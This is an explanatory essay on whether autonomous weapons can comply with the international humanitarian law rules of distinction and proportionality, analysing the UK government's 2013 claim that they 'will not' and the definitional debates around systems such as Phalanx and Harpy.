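# Whether autonomous weapons can meet the rules of distinction and proportionality, and the UK's 2013 position that they will not

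## The rules of war and the weapons in question

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, limits how the parties to a war may fight. Two of its rules provide most of the protection civilians have from attack. Under the rule of distinction, an attacker may aim only at combatants, civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Under the rule of proportionality, an attacker must give up an attack, even on a lawful target, if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Lawyers, armed forces and campaigners have argued for more than a decade over whether such a weapon can meet these two rules.

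On 17 June 2013 a UK minister told the House of Commons that autonomous weapons "will not" meet the law, but refused to back a moratorium on them. If no autonomous weapon can ever comply, existing law already rules all of them out and a treaty banning them would add little. If the claim was true only of the machines of 2013, it becomes less reassuring as sensors and software improve. The claim is also complicated by the fact that navies had by then been using weapons that were arguably autonomous for more than thirty years.

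### Whom the law binds

International humanitarian law (IHL) is separate from the law on whether a state may go to war, and it binds states and organised armed groups on both sides, whoever started the fighting. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is the Geneva organisation that promotes and helps to develop IHL. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) says that states and armed groups are abstractions, so the law works only through the decisions and actions of human beings, a point that recurs throughout the debate. People who commit serious breaches can also be tried for war crimes.

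The rules come from treaties, which bind the states that join them, and from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. Customary law develops from the general practice of states when they follow that practice because they believe the law requires it. The most relevant treaty here is Additional Protocol I (*Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, 1977). The UK is a party to it. The United States and Israel are not, but the core rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions bind them as customary law. The customary rules also apply in civil wars, which the Protocol mostly does not cover. The duty to review new weapons is less clearly part of customary law, though the US armed forces carry out such reviews under their own regulations.

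### The articles

The basic rule, in Article 48 of Additional Protocol I, is that the parties to a conflict must at all times distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and must direct their operations only against military objectives.

Article 52 sets a two-part test for whether an object is a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or neutralising it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A tank is a military objective by nature, but many objects are military objectives only temporarily because the test depends on current circumstances. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus, which is a military objective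 by use while it carries soldiers and is protected again once it returns to purely civilian work. If an attacker doubts whether a house, school or place of worship is serving a military purpose, Article 52 requires the attacker to presume that it is not.

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks: those not directed at a specific military objective, those using a method or means of combat that cannot be directed at one, and those using a method or means whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. An attack can be indiscriminate because of how a weapon is used, as when a soldier sprays a town with an accurate rifle, or because of the weapon itself, as when a crew carefully aims a rocket that cannot reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

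Article 51(5)(b) sets out the rule of proportionality. It treats as indiscriminate any attack expected to cause incidental civilian death, injury or damage that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Because the rule compares expected harm with anticipated advantage, the test is what the attacker could foresee, not what the attack actually caused. The Protocol gives no number or formula for "excessive".

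Article 57 turns these prohibitions into a procedure. It imposes a duty of constant care to spare civilians, and then gives particular duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and that the law does not specially protect it;
- choose means and methods of attack so as to avoid civilian harm, or at least keep it to a minimum;
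- refrain from launching an attack if they expect it to cause excessive civilian harm.

Anyone conducting an attack must cancel or suspend it if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm will be excessive. Attackers must give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit. Where several military objectives would yield a similar advantage, they must choose the one whose attack endangers civilians least.

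These rules apply to attacks, which Article 49 defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". Because the definition includes defensive fire, the rules apply in full to a gun that fires only to protect its own ship.

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", breach the Protocol or any other international law that applies to that state.

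### Selecting and engaging

States have not agreed on a legal definition of an autonomous weapon, but most working definitions rest on the same two functions. The US Department of Defense defines it as a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Hardly anyone disputes that "engage" means using force against a target, but "select" is harder to define. An older ICRC formula, which the Lieber Institute's *The Future of Warfare* recommends as a starting point, extends "select" to searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking a target as well as choosing it.

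In the ICRC's current account, a person activates the weapon, its sensors measure such things as heat, shape, speed or radio emissions, and it strikes when the readings match a generalised "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates it therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which particular object or person will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The weapon does not need artificial intelligence to work this way. The definition excludes an aircraft that steers itself but leaves the choice of target to its crew. It also excludes software that only recommends targets to human analysts, because a person must still make a decision before any force is used.

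Existing weapons fall along a scale of autonomy. At one end is the remotely piloted drone, such as the American Reaper. The crew may be thousands of miles away, but they view the target through the drone's cameras, choose it and release the weapon.

Homing missiles are a little further along. The American HARM missile follows the emissions of an enemy radar, and when a pilot fires it at a radar already picked out, the missile only refines its aim. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari, professor of public international law at the University of Exeter, excludes such weapons from the category of autonomous weapons for that reason. But if the crew launches the same kind of missile to home in on any radar of a certain type within a search area, the weapon has begun to select targets. American policy has a middle class of "semi-autonomous" weapons, which engage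 only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One example of that class given at an ICRC expert meeting (2014) was a munition that flies to a location and then searches for any tank in the area. Sari, however, considers finding individual members of a category to be the typical task of an autonomous weapon.

Landmines are hard to place on the scale. A mine explodes at the presence or touch of a person or vehicle, without anyone choosing the victim. The ICRC therefore counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and as a warning of what happens when such weapons are used with few limits. Sari disagrees with this classification because a typical mine only reacts, without applying criteria or choosing between possible targets. States have in any case dealt with mines under separate treaties.

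A ship's automatic missile defence has a better claim to being autonomous. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states have since adopted it. In automatic mode it searches, detects, evaluates threats, tracks, fires and checks whether it has hit, all without operator input during the engagement, because an incoming missile leaves people too little time to respond. An operator can watch and stop the firing. US policy classes such weapons as supervised autonomous weapons. British officials told UN talks in 2018 that Phalanx detects targets using parameters its controller has set, but does not both detect and select them by its own reasoning.

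People are less involved in attacks by loitering munitions, small aircraft that circle over an area and dive onto a target when they find one. Israel's Harpy searches for radars. It compares each signal it picks up with a library of hostile signatures and attacks a match without human confirmation. The people who launch it choose the type of target and the search area, but not the particular radar it attacks.

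At the far end are drones that use cameras and trained software to recognise objects and pick one to strike. In the best-known report of such a weapon in battle, a UN panel of experts wrote that the Turkish-made Kargu-2 was used against retreating forces in Libya in March 2020 and had a true "fire, forget and find" capability. Sari is cautious about how much this proves, because even at face value the account does not establish that the drone carried out the earlier steps of targeting, such as developing a target from intelligence and checking that it is lawful. He expects deployed weapons to keep handling only the last steps, matching what they sense against a profile that people wrote beforehand.

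Article 57 is awkward to apply to weapons from Phalanx onward because they strike some time after activation. The ICRC holds that each engagement is an attack and that the attack begins at activation. On that view, the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period of its operation. Sari instead argues that the duty to verify applies to the actual person or object about to be struck, so nobody can fully discharge it before the weapon has found that target.

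### The wording of September 2026

Since 2014 states have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. On 4 September 2026 its Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (the GGE on LAWS) adopted a report. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the report a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The report is not binding law, but it contains a description of these weapons that every state in the group accepted.

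Under paragraph 25, a lethal autonomous weapon system is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without human intervention, and the engagement must be of a kind that leads to loss of life.

Sari criticised this formula in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), on the blog EJIL: Talk! His first doubt is about the words "operating together". Earlier drafts used tighter wording, such as "functionally integrated combination" in the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December of that year. Under that wording, a component belonged to the weapon system only if the weapon needed it to work. A military weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without the data, so the station is not part of the weapon. The group's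 chair said that the new phrase conveys the same meaning, but Sari is not convinced. In a modern network, a sensor may spot a target, a computer may confirm it and a third device may strike, and the roles can change from hour to hour. Under the looser phrase, it may be impossible to say in advance which pieces of equipment make up the weapon.

The word "capable" broadens the definition further. Read literally, it could make a sensor part of an autonomous weapon just because the sensor can supply one with data. States might then have to conduct Article 36 reviews of equipment that nobody would ordinarily call a weapon, and Sari finds it unclear whether the group intended this.

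The verbs are also unsettled. The drafts dropped "identify" in May 2025 and restored it in December, and Sari's longer paper finds at least five senses of the word in the group's debates. These range from detecting an object, to matching it to a stored profile, to making the legal finding that it is a military objective. Harpy identifies radars if the word means matching a signal to a library, but not if it means reaching a legal conclusion, which few if any weapons in service do. The reference to loss of life could create a similar problem for a gun like Phalanx, whose usual targets are missiles with nobody aboard.

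### Unlawful in itself, or unlawful in a particular use

The debate often conflates two claims that need different evidence. The first is that a weapon is unlawful in itself because nobody can aim it at a military objective or limit its effects as the law requires, so no state may use it anywhere. The second is that a particular use of a weapon is unlawful, in which case states may still use it in other places and against other targets. Article 36 requires a reviewing state to consider both, because it covers weapons whose use would be prohibited "in some or all circumstances".

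A munition that homes in on radar signals may comply with the law over a desert where the only emitters belong to enemy air defences. Over a port city, the same munition may find a genuine military radar on the roof of an apartment block. That radar matches the target signature just as well, but its signal doesn't show how many people live underneath, and the attack may well be disproportionate. If so, the fault lies with whoever sent the munition there.

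The ICRC considers a weapon unlawful in itself unless it can be used lawfully in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. Under a more permissive reading, a weapon is unlawful in itself only if it has no lawful use at all. Neither reading requires that a weapon never make mistakes. Even *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, from ICRAC, a network of academics who campaign for limits on military robots, acknowledges that distinction "cannot demand absolute perfection of machines", since humans are incapable of it, and cannot forbid a responsible commander from taking some risk of a mistake.

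The ICRC does think that some autonomous weapons fail the test by design. Its main example is a weapon whose user cannot understand, predict or explain what it will do, especially one that keeps learning after activation and so may apply force in ways the user did not foresee. The ICRC calls using such a weapon "tantamount to blind firing". It is nearly as doubtful about complex swarms whose collective behaviour can be forecast only as a range of probabilities. The draft that went to the expert group's last session had a matching prohibition on using these systems where their effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The ICRC's working paper urged states to keep that prohibition.

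Most weapons now in service are not of that kind. The ICRC reports that armed forces typically use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with an operator supervising in real time. It also warns that these limits are loosening. Still, a naval gun such as Phalanx, which shoots down missiles over open sea, is a strong counterexample to the claim that every weapon that selects and engages targets on its own is inherently unlawful. Anyone making that claim has to define autonomy in a way that excludes Phalanx, or limit the claim to harder tasks, such as finding fighters among civilians. Whether the minister was right to say "will not" therefore depends first on which weapons he had in mind, and then on the technology.

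## What the UK government said in 2013 and how it argued

Alistair Burt, a junior minister at the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, said in a 2013 speech that autonomous weapons "will not" meet the rules of distinction and proportionality. He could draw on only a 2011 Ministry of Defence discussion paper, a few parliamentary answers, and a statement that a British diplomat had read out in Geneva less than three weeks earlier. These texts do not all use "autonomous" in the same sense, which causes much of the difficulty with his speech.

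### The doctrine note of 2011

The longest of these texts is the UK Ministry of Defence's *The UK Approach to Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), also known as Joint Doctrine Note 2/11. It deals mostly with drones, and it was not settled policy. Shields explained in a review for the RAF's *Air Power Review*, also titled *Joint Doctrine Note 2/11*, that such notes go through less rigorous staffing than formal doctrine so that they can appear quickly and start a debate. The Ministry's doctrine centre, which wrote the note, stated in the preface that the note did not describe a consensus.

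The centre separated automated machines from autonomous ones. An automated machine responds to its sensors by following rules that people wrote beforehand, so anyone who knows the rules can predict what it will do. An autonomous machine understands "higher level intent and direction", perceives its surroundings and chooses its own course of action. Its overall activity is predictable, but its individual actions may not be. The centre then set a much stricter standard, saying that autonomous machines would "in effect, be self-aware" and would need a human's level of situational understanding. No unmanned aircraft in service or in development met that standard. A machine that ran a very complicated set of rules would still count as automated, even if its manufacturer called it autonomous.

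Few others set such a high standard for calling a weapon autonomous. Under this definition, Israel's radar-hunting Harpy would count only as automated. A government that uses the definition can truthfully deny having autonomous weapons while owning weapons that choose and strike targets by themselves. The centre departed from the definition in its chapter on ethics, where it gave C-RAM, a land-based gun that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds, as an example of an autonomous weapon already in use.

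The centre's legal argument began with a drone that searches an area for a certain type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who then authorises an attack. Legally, that is no different from an attack by a manned aircraft. The centre wrote that it would be "only a small technical step" from there to let the drone fire based on its own sensors, without consulting a human. This "would be entirely legal" if someone could show that the controlling system properly assessed military necessity, humanity, distinction and proportionality, and that it satisfied the rules of engagement.

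So two years before Burt spoke, the Ministry's own doctrine writers accepted that a machine might one day comply with the rules. They thought this would be hard because distinction and proportionality contain ambiguities that call for "sophisticated judgement", and a machine would probably need some form of artificial intelligence to cope with them. They reported that most estimates put such artificial intelligence between five and fifteen years away. But for targets that are easy to distinguish in uncluttered surroundings, they thought "a degree of autonomous operation is probably achievable now", and pointed to data from two British missile programmes, Brimstone and ALARM. They added that the Ministry had no current intention of developing weapons that operate without human intervention in the chain of command and control.

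The centre was also uneasy about accountability. Legal responsibility for an attack rests with the last person to order it, which assumes that the weapon will behave predictably after the order. The centre expected predictability to fall as missions grew longer and more complex, and concluded that somebody would have to supervise such missions over a two-way data link. In the note's ethics chapter, it wrote that to a robotic system "a school bus and a tank are the same", but also that a robot cannot hate and would not commit a massacre out of anger. According to Drone Wars UK's *New MoD document on use of drones, same old spin*, the press coverage so horrified the Ministry that it took the note off its website for six months.

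### Lord Astor's answers

In a written answer to Parliament on 7 March 2013, Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, took a firmer position. He said that no planned offensive system was to have "the capability to prosecute targets without involving a human" in the decision. This statement did not cover defensive guns such as Phalanx.

Lord Astor faced questions in the House of Lords on 26 March, as recorded in *Armed Forces* (2013) in Hansard, Parliament's official record. He said that fully autonomous weapons did not exist and were unlikely to for many years, "if at all". The Royal Navy had a few defensive systems that could run in automatic mode, but naval personnel always set the parameters. Lord West of Spithead, a former head of the Navy, was confused by this. He saw considerable merit in autonomous defences against missiles and torpedoes, and asked whether the government had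 stopped developing them. Lord Astor replied that an automatic system reacts to a small number of stimuli in the same way each time, like a car's gearbox changing gear at a certain speed. A fully autonomous system relies on artificial intelligence to make high-level decisions in a complex environment, and nobody might be able to predict the results in detail. He then promised, as Burt would in June, that "the operation of weapons systems will always—always—be under human control". He added that rules of engagement can, as a matter of policy, be stricter than the law.

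An MP had asked Burt whether he would call for an international ban. In a written answer on 6 March, Burt said that existing IHL was sufficient to regulate the use of these weapons, and that the government therefore had no plans to call for one.

In *Killer Robots*, an April 2013 policy paper, the British campaign group Article 36, named after the Protocol's rule on weapons reviews, welcomed the government's promise of human control. But it found the promise hard to reconcile with the Ministry's doctrine note, which called attacks without human authorisation potentially "entirely legal". The group argued that if the government thought such weapons incompatible with IHL, it should say so and support a treaty that made this explicit. It saw even more reason to make human control a legal requirement if the government thought the weapons compatible. Two months later Burt said they were incompatible,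 but he still refused to support new rules.

### The Heyns report

Most of the legal reasoning in the Commons debate came from *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (Heyns, 2013). Christof Heyns wrote it as a special rapporteur, an independent expert whom the UN Human Rights Council appoints to report to it. The report examined autonomous weapons, which he called "lethal autonomous robotics" (LARs). Heyns counted much less capable machines as autonomous than the British doctrine centre had. For him, an automatic machine, such as a household appliance, works in a structured, predictable environment, while an autonomous one can function in an open and changing environment. His definition of autonomy did not involve free will or sentience.

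On distinction, Heyns listed three likely obstacles: inadequate sensors, a robot's inability to understand context, and the difficulty of turning the legal language defining non-combatants into a computer program. Robots would struggle to tell whether a soldier was wounded or surrendering. They would do worse in insurgencies, where fighters often wear no uniform and can be identified only by their conduct. But Heyns also noted that a robot could move closer to an unknown person and hold its fire until fired at, whereas a frightened soldier might shoot at once out of an instinct for survival.

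Heyns was more doubtful about proportionality. The rule depends on context and on subjective estimates of value, and a target's value changes from moment to moment in a conflict. Lawyers interpret the rule by appealing to "common sense", "good faith" and what a reasonable military commander would do, and Heyns reported that it is widely understood to involve "distinctively human judgement". He wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether programmers could ever translate such ideas into software.

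He then asked whether LARs would always or never meet these standards, and thought the answer was "probably less absolute". A weapon that only returns fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, but one that has to distinguish a civilian carrying a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes might not. In his conclusions he found it "foreseeable that they could comply under certain circumstances", especially alongside human soldiers, and put the burden of proof on whoever wanted to deploy them.

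Heyns recommended that every state adopt a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring, deploying and using LARs until states had agreed on an international framework. He based this partly on uncertainty about whether LARs could comply with the law, not on a finding that they never could, since controls are easier to agree on before armies and manufacturers have invested in a weapon. He also objected that letting a machine decide whom to kill may be inherently wrong, even if the weapon complied perfectly. A government that replies only that existing law already rules out unlawful weapons does not answer this moral objection.

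### The Human Rights Council, 30 May 2013

Heyns presented the report in Geneva on 30 May, and about two dozen states responded. Mary Wareham transcribed their responses in *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). She coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in London that April.

The British diplomat Chris Lomax told the Council that IHL governs weapons that select and engage targets "without human agency", and that other forums were better suited to discussing them. He said the UK considered existing international law "sufficient to regulate the use of such systems" and had no plans to call for or support an international ban. He did not mention a moratorium or suggest that such weapons would be unlawful. His reference to regulating their use seems to imply that some uses would be lawful.

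In *UN report calls for moratorium on development of Killer Robots*, published by the United Nations Association in Britain (UNA-UK), Thomas Nash, the director of Article 36, called it "meaningless and even disingenuous" to declare the existing rules sufficient before any public or parliamentary debate on the subject. The House of Commons held a debate on it eighteen days later.

### The Commons debate of 17 June 2013

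Nia Griffith, the Labour MP for Llanelli, secured an adjournment debate, a half-hour slot at the end of the day in which an MP raises a subject and a minister replies, without a vote. Her *MP calls for ban on Killer Robots* (2013) gave her aim as international regulation to limit the development and deployment of autonomous weapons. The debate began at 10:01 pm and the House adjourned at 10:31 pm (Hansard, 2013).

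Griffith took most of her case from Heyns. She warned that nobody might be legally responsible for what LARs did, that they would make war easier to start, and that hackers might turn them against their owners. She spent two sentences on IHL. She said that "robots may never be able to meet the requirements of international humanitarian law", because distinction and proportionality both require a "distinctively human ability" to grasp context and to judge what things are worth. She added that the open-ended rule of proportionality, combined with a complex battlefield, could make LARs behave unexpectedly. She asked for the government's view of Heyns's four recommendations to states: a national moratorium, a public commitment to IHL and human rights law, openness about weapons reviews, and participation in international talks.

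She had sent Burt her speech that afternoon, and he had discussed it with officials, so his reply is unlikely to have been a slip of the tongue. He told the House that he had noticed her phrase about robots that "may never" meet the requirements of IHL, and continued: "She is absolutely correct; they will not." He said Britain could not develop systems that would breach IHL, which was why it was not developing such robots and why existing law "should prevent their development".

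In the rest of his speech, Burt accepted Griffith's definition of LARs. He said the UK had no such weapons, did not intend to develop them, and would always keep its weapons under human control. The government would not turn this policy into a national moratorium, but it was ready to join international talks and thought the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the right place for them. Burt also promised to put the policy on weapons reviews in the House of Commons Library.

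Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat, asked Burt what would stop British companies from developing such weapons for export. He answered that the law on weapons would prevent anyone from developing them and they would not meet the export criteria. Labour's Paul Flynn asked how LARs differed from a naval weapon already in use that worked entirely automatically once someone had set its parameters. Burt said that setting the parameters was "the human element". He accepted that nobody needed to press a button for each missile that a ship's defences fired, but said LARs would be "a step beyond, which no one has reached".

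### The dispute over Britain's isolation

Griffith told the House that the UK had been the only state in Geneva to oppose a moratorium, and that many states had pledged to support one. Burt doubted both points. He thought that support was "far less than indicated", that many states had expressed no opinion, and that the French and American positions were very similar to the British one.

The transcripts support Griffith's numbers. Only Sierra Leone and Cuba clearly endorsed the moratorium. Pakistan wanted to go further and consider a ban on use. Speaking also for the 56 states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, it asked whether national moratoriums would be enough or whether states should start work towards a ban. Germany left the moratorium out of its list of recommendations worth considering. China wanted more study. Griffith also said that every state except the UK agreed on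 the need for further debate. But Wareham recorded that no state opposed further discussion, and the UK had only asked to hold it elsewhere.

Griffith was right that Britain stood out. Wareham found that it was the only state to openly oppose a ban, though many others did not endorse one either. The United States expressed no view on a ban. France said that it neither had nor intended to acquire robotic weapons able to fire independently, and insisted on preserving the human role in the decision to open fire. Both countries agreed with Britain that the Human Rights Council was the wrong place to discuss the subject.

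### The argument step by step

Burt never set out his reasoning in order. If Griffith's reasons are supplied at the point where he adopted her conclusion, it runs as follows:

1. LARs are weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.
2. Distinction and proportionality require a human ability to understand context and to make subjective estimates of value.
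3. Machines do not have this ability and will not acquire it.
4. So LARs will not meet the requirements of IHL.
5. IHL governs the development of weapons as well as their use, and states may not develop weapons that would breach it.
6. So existing law should prevent the development of LARs, and no moratorium is needed.

Burt stated steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 himself. Step 2 is Griffith's, assembled from Heyns. In Heyns's report, the "distinctively human judgement" and the estimates of value concern proportionality, while his worries about distinction concern sensors, context and the translation of legal terms into code. Griffith combined the two sets of worries and applied the result to both rules. This made the argument tidier but obscured the fact that some of the obstacles to distinction are technical and might shrink as technology improves. She also left out Heyns's view that LARs could comply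 in some circumstances.

Burt quoted Griffith but stopped just before her reasons, and he offered none of his own about either rule. Later in the speech he named "discrimination" (another word for distinction) and proportionality among the principles that the law of armed conflict upholds, but he did not explain why a machine would fail to meet them. This makes step 3 the weakest part of the argument. Griffith said that machines "may never" meet the rules, which leaves open that they one day will. Burt told her that she was "absolutely correct", but he made the stronger claim that they "will not".

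To get from step 4 to step 6, Burt also needed to show that LARs are unlawful in themselves, and nothing he took from Griffith showed this. If LARs would break the law only in some places and against some targets, as Heyns thought likely, existing law would restrict their use without preventing their development.

### Tensions in the speech

In several passages Burt seemed to hold back from the conclusion. Early on he said that in the UK's view international law would prevent the development of LARs, "but whether or not that is the case" British policy was clear. This qualification suggests that the government was not entirely sure of its legal argument.

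In reply to the question about a moratorium, he also described British policy as "more restrictive" than the law requires. But a policy of not building LARs is stricter than the law only if IHL permits them. His statement that the Geneva Conventions and their protocols are robust enough "to regulate the development and use of these weapon systems" raises the same problem, because there is little use to regulate if the weapons can never be lawful. The group Article 36 noticed this straight away. It thought "will not" was a significantly stronger barrier than the position of 30 May, but found the positions consistent only if "regulate" means "prohibit", and asked the government to clarify which it meant.

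Towards the end Burt told the House that nobody could know how the technology would develop. He said it would be wrong to deny the armed forces "legitimate and effective capabilities", so the UK must "reserve the right to develop and use technology as it evolves", within established international law. He may have meant only technology that falls short of LARs, such as better automatic defences. But he had also said there were "no plans at present" to develop LARs. UNA-UK's *Parliamentary debate* found those words at odds with the claim that LARs will not be able to comply with the law.

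Burt twice accepted Griffith's definition, which a Phalanx ship-defence gun in automatic mode appears to satisfy, but he excluded such guns because a person sets their parameters. Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *United Kingdom debating killer robots* records that the Ministry of Defence had given a different reason in April, which was that a human operator "oversees the entire engagement". Overseeing an engagement requires much more human involvement than setting parameters. The people who launch a Harpy set its parameters, but nobody oversees its attack, so Burt's test would exclude Harpy from LARs but the Ministry's reason would not. Article 36 had already pointed out that nobody envisages a weapon for which no human sets any parameters.

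Burt had called the American attitude very similar to Britain's, but the two governments classified these weapons differently. In Geneva, the United States said that some existing systems, such as its ship-based Aegis and land-based Patriot missile defences, "meet the basic definition of an autonomous weapon" in Heyns's report.

### Three readings of "they will not"

The sentence could mean that no weapon that selects and engages targets by itself will ever comply with IHL. The plain wording supports this reading, as does Burt's replacement of "may never" with something stronger. He also told Munt that the law would prevent anyone from developing such a weapon, and he did not limit this to the present. But if he meant that no such weapon could ever comply, it is hard to see why he called British policy stricter than the law or spoke only of "no plans at present".

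The sentence can instead be read as a forecast that machines will not be good enough for as long as anyone in 2013 could foresee. Burt said that LARs were unlikely to exist "for many years, if at all" and that the whole matter was "far beyond the present technology". This reading would explain why the government reserved the right to use technology as it evolves, and it fits the doctrine note, in which compliance depends on artificial intelligence that did not yet exist. But it weakens the case against a moratorium, because the forecast could be wrong, and the law would no longer prevent the development of these machines if they improved enough to comply.

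The sentence might also be true by definition. If any weapon with human-set parameters is "automatic", then LARs are by definition outside human control, and we would expect them to break the law. Burt's reply to Flynn and Lord Astor's reference to a gearbox both suggest this reading. On this reading, no evidence about technology could disprove "will not", but the sentence applies to no weapon that anyone had built or was likely to build. The doctrine note's definition doesn't support the sentence either. It requires an autonomous machine to understand a situation as well as a human does, which is roughly the ability that, according to step 3, machines will never have. A machine that met this definition would be the one best placed to comply with the law.

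Reading the position as a forecast fits more of the speech than the other two readings do, though Burt relied on the definition whenever ship defences came up. His later reply to UNA-UK, which had urged the government to ban LARs pre-emptively, also supports this reading. UNA-UK's *MoD and FCO respond to letters on Killer Robots* reports that the reply did not rule out the UK developing such systems in the future. Burt wrote that IHL provided "the right safeguards" if other states chose to develop them. If he had believed that no such weapon could ever be lawful, he would have had no reason to leave UK development open.

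Campaigners kept pressing the government on the two vaguest points in Burt's speech, its case against a moratorium and the amount of human control it required. Article 36 observed that the only reason Burt had given against a moratorium was his estimate of how few states wanted one, and that a government with so strong a national position could easily formalise it. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots thought the promises of human control could become the basis of a strong policy, but no minister had said how much control was enough. Burt's answer in the debate was "an appropriate level of command authority and control". Article 36's *Letter from UK Government reiterates position on killer robots*, written after the group had seen a letter from Burt, argued that the officials who review new British weapons must already be using a more exact definition, since otherwise they could not tell whether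 a weapon complied with the policy. The group said it would keep pressing the government to publish that definition.

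## Distinction: whether a machine can tell lawful targets from protected people

The rule of distinction, which Burt did not examine in his speech, requires several kinds of judgement. Some depend mainly on a target's physical features, which cameras, radar and microphones can measure. Others depend on what a person intends or what is happening nearby. A machine that recognises tanks almost perfectly may still be unable to tell whether a man climbing out of one is surrendering.

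### The judgements the rule contains

Tanks, warships, fighter jets and military radars are military objectives by nature. The ICRC considers them the least risky targets for an autonomous weapon, because their contribution to the fighting changes little from day to day and they seldom resemble civilian objects. A weapon that targets a type of submarine by sonar signature and direction of travel is unlikely to sink a merchant ship.

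Other objects become military objectives through their location, purpose or use. The ICRC's examples are a hill, a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, and a hotel where troops are staying temporarily. The hill and the bridge look no different once they become military objectives. To judge purpose, an attacker has to work out what the enemy intends, and the ICRC thinks the clues are too varied to fit into a generalised target profile. Even use can be hard to see, because a weapon that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may find similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

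Soldiers of a regular army are lawful targets whether they are fighting, cooking or asleep, except for medical and religious personnel and anyone who is hors de combat (out of the fight). If they wear uniforms, their appearance provides most of the information a machine needs to identify them as lawful targets, though the machine also has to tell one army's uniform from another's.

Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance on what that means, with three criteria that a civilian's act must meet together:

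- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to damage a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- Direct causation: the act causes that harm in one causal step, or forms an integral part of a coordinated operation that does.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to help one party to the conflict at the expense of another.

Saito, Godsoe and Tan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, give the guidance's examples of direct causation. A civilian who keeps lookout during an ambush takes a direct part, even if the ambush would have worked without one. A civilian who assembles or smuggles the components of a roadside bomb does not, although whoever plants and detonates it does. The bomb-maker only builds up a side's capacity to do harm later, and harm in unspecified future operations does not count, as Every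 Casualty's *Civilians participating in hostilities* explains. Appearance is misleading in both cases, since the lookout, a lawful target, may be a teenager standing at a corner with a phone, while the bomb-maker, who is protected, is handling explosives.

Lawyers also dispute the criteria. In *Totality of the Circumstances*, Krebsbach (2017) argues that the ICRC gives humanitarian concerns too much weight against military necessity. An engineer programming the test would first have to choose a version, and two allied armies might choose differently.

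Article 41 of Additional Protocol I defines people as hors de combat if they are in the enemy's power, clearly express an intention to surrender, or are unconscious or so badly wounded or sick that they cannot defend themselves. They are protected from attack only if they refrain from hostile acts and do not try to escape.

Article 50 requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. The Protocol does not say how much doubt is enough. According to the ICRC, the attacker must consider whether there are enough indications to warrant an attack in the conditions at the time. When the UK ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that it understood the rule to apply only where substantial doubt remained after an assessment of the available information, and not to override a commander's duty to protect his troops.

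| Judgement | What sensors can measure | What depends on intention or context |
|---|---|---|
| Object that is military by nature | Shape, heat, sound, radio emissions | Whether destroying it still offers an advantage |
| Object that is military by location, purpose or use | The object, and sometimes troops in or near it | Why it matters to the enemy, and for how long |
| Uniformed combatant | Uniform, weapon, vehicle | Whether the person is out of the fight |
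| Civilian taking a direct part | Movements, anything carried | The likely harm, its cause, and whose side the act serves |
| Surrender | Raised hands, dropped weapon, white cloth | What the gesture means in that place |
| Wounds or sickness | Posture, movement, body heat | Whether the person can still fight and is trying to |
| Doubt | A confidence score | Whether the evidence is strong enough in that place |

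### Four hard cases

Farmers in many countries own guns to guard their animals. A farmer who only carries a rifle across a field harms nobody, so he fails the first criterion and keeps his protection. If he fires at looters who are attacking his house, he causes harm directly, but there is no belligerent nexus because he is defending himself and not helping either army. If he fires at a passing patrol to help the other side, he meets all three criteria and soldiers may shoot him while he does it. In all three cases, a camera would record a man with a rifle. The ICRC gives a similar example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He takes a direct part in hostilities if he means to supply the enemy, but not if he means to sell the weapons for his own profit.

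A machine could judge the farmer more accurately by waiting to see whether he fires at a patrol. A sensor can detect that conduct, which would resolve most of the doubt about him. The lookout is harder to judge because he may never do anything that looks hostile.

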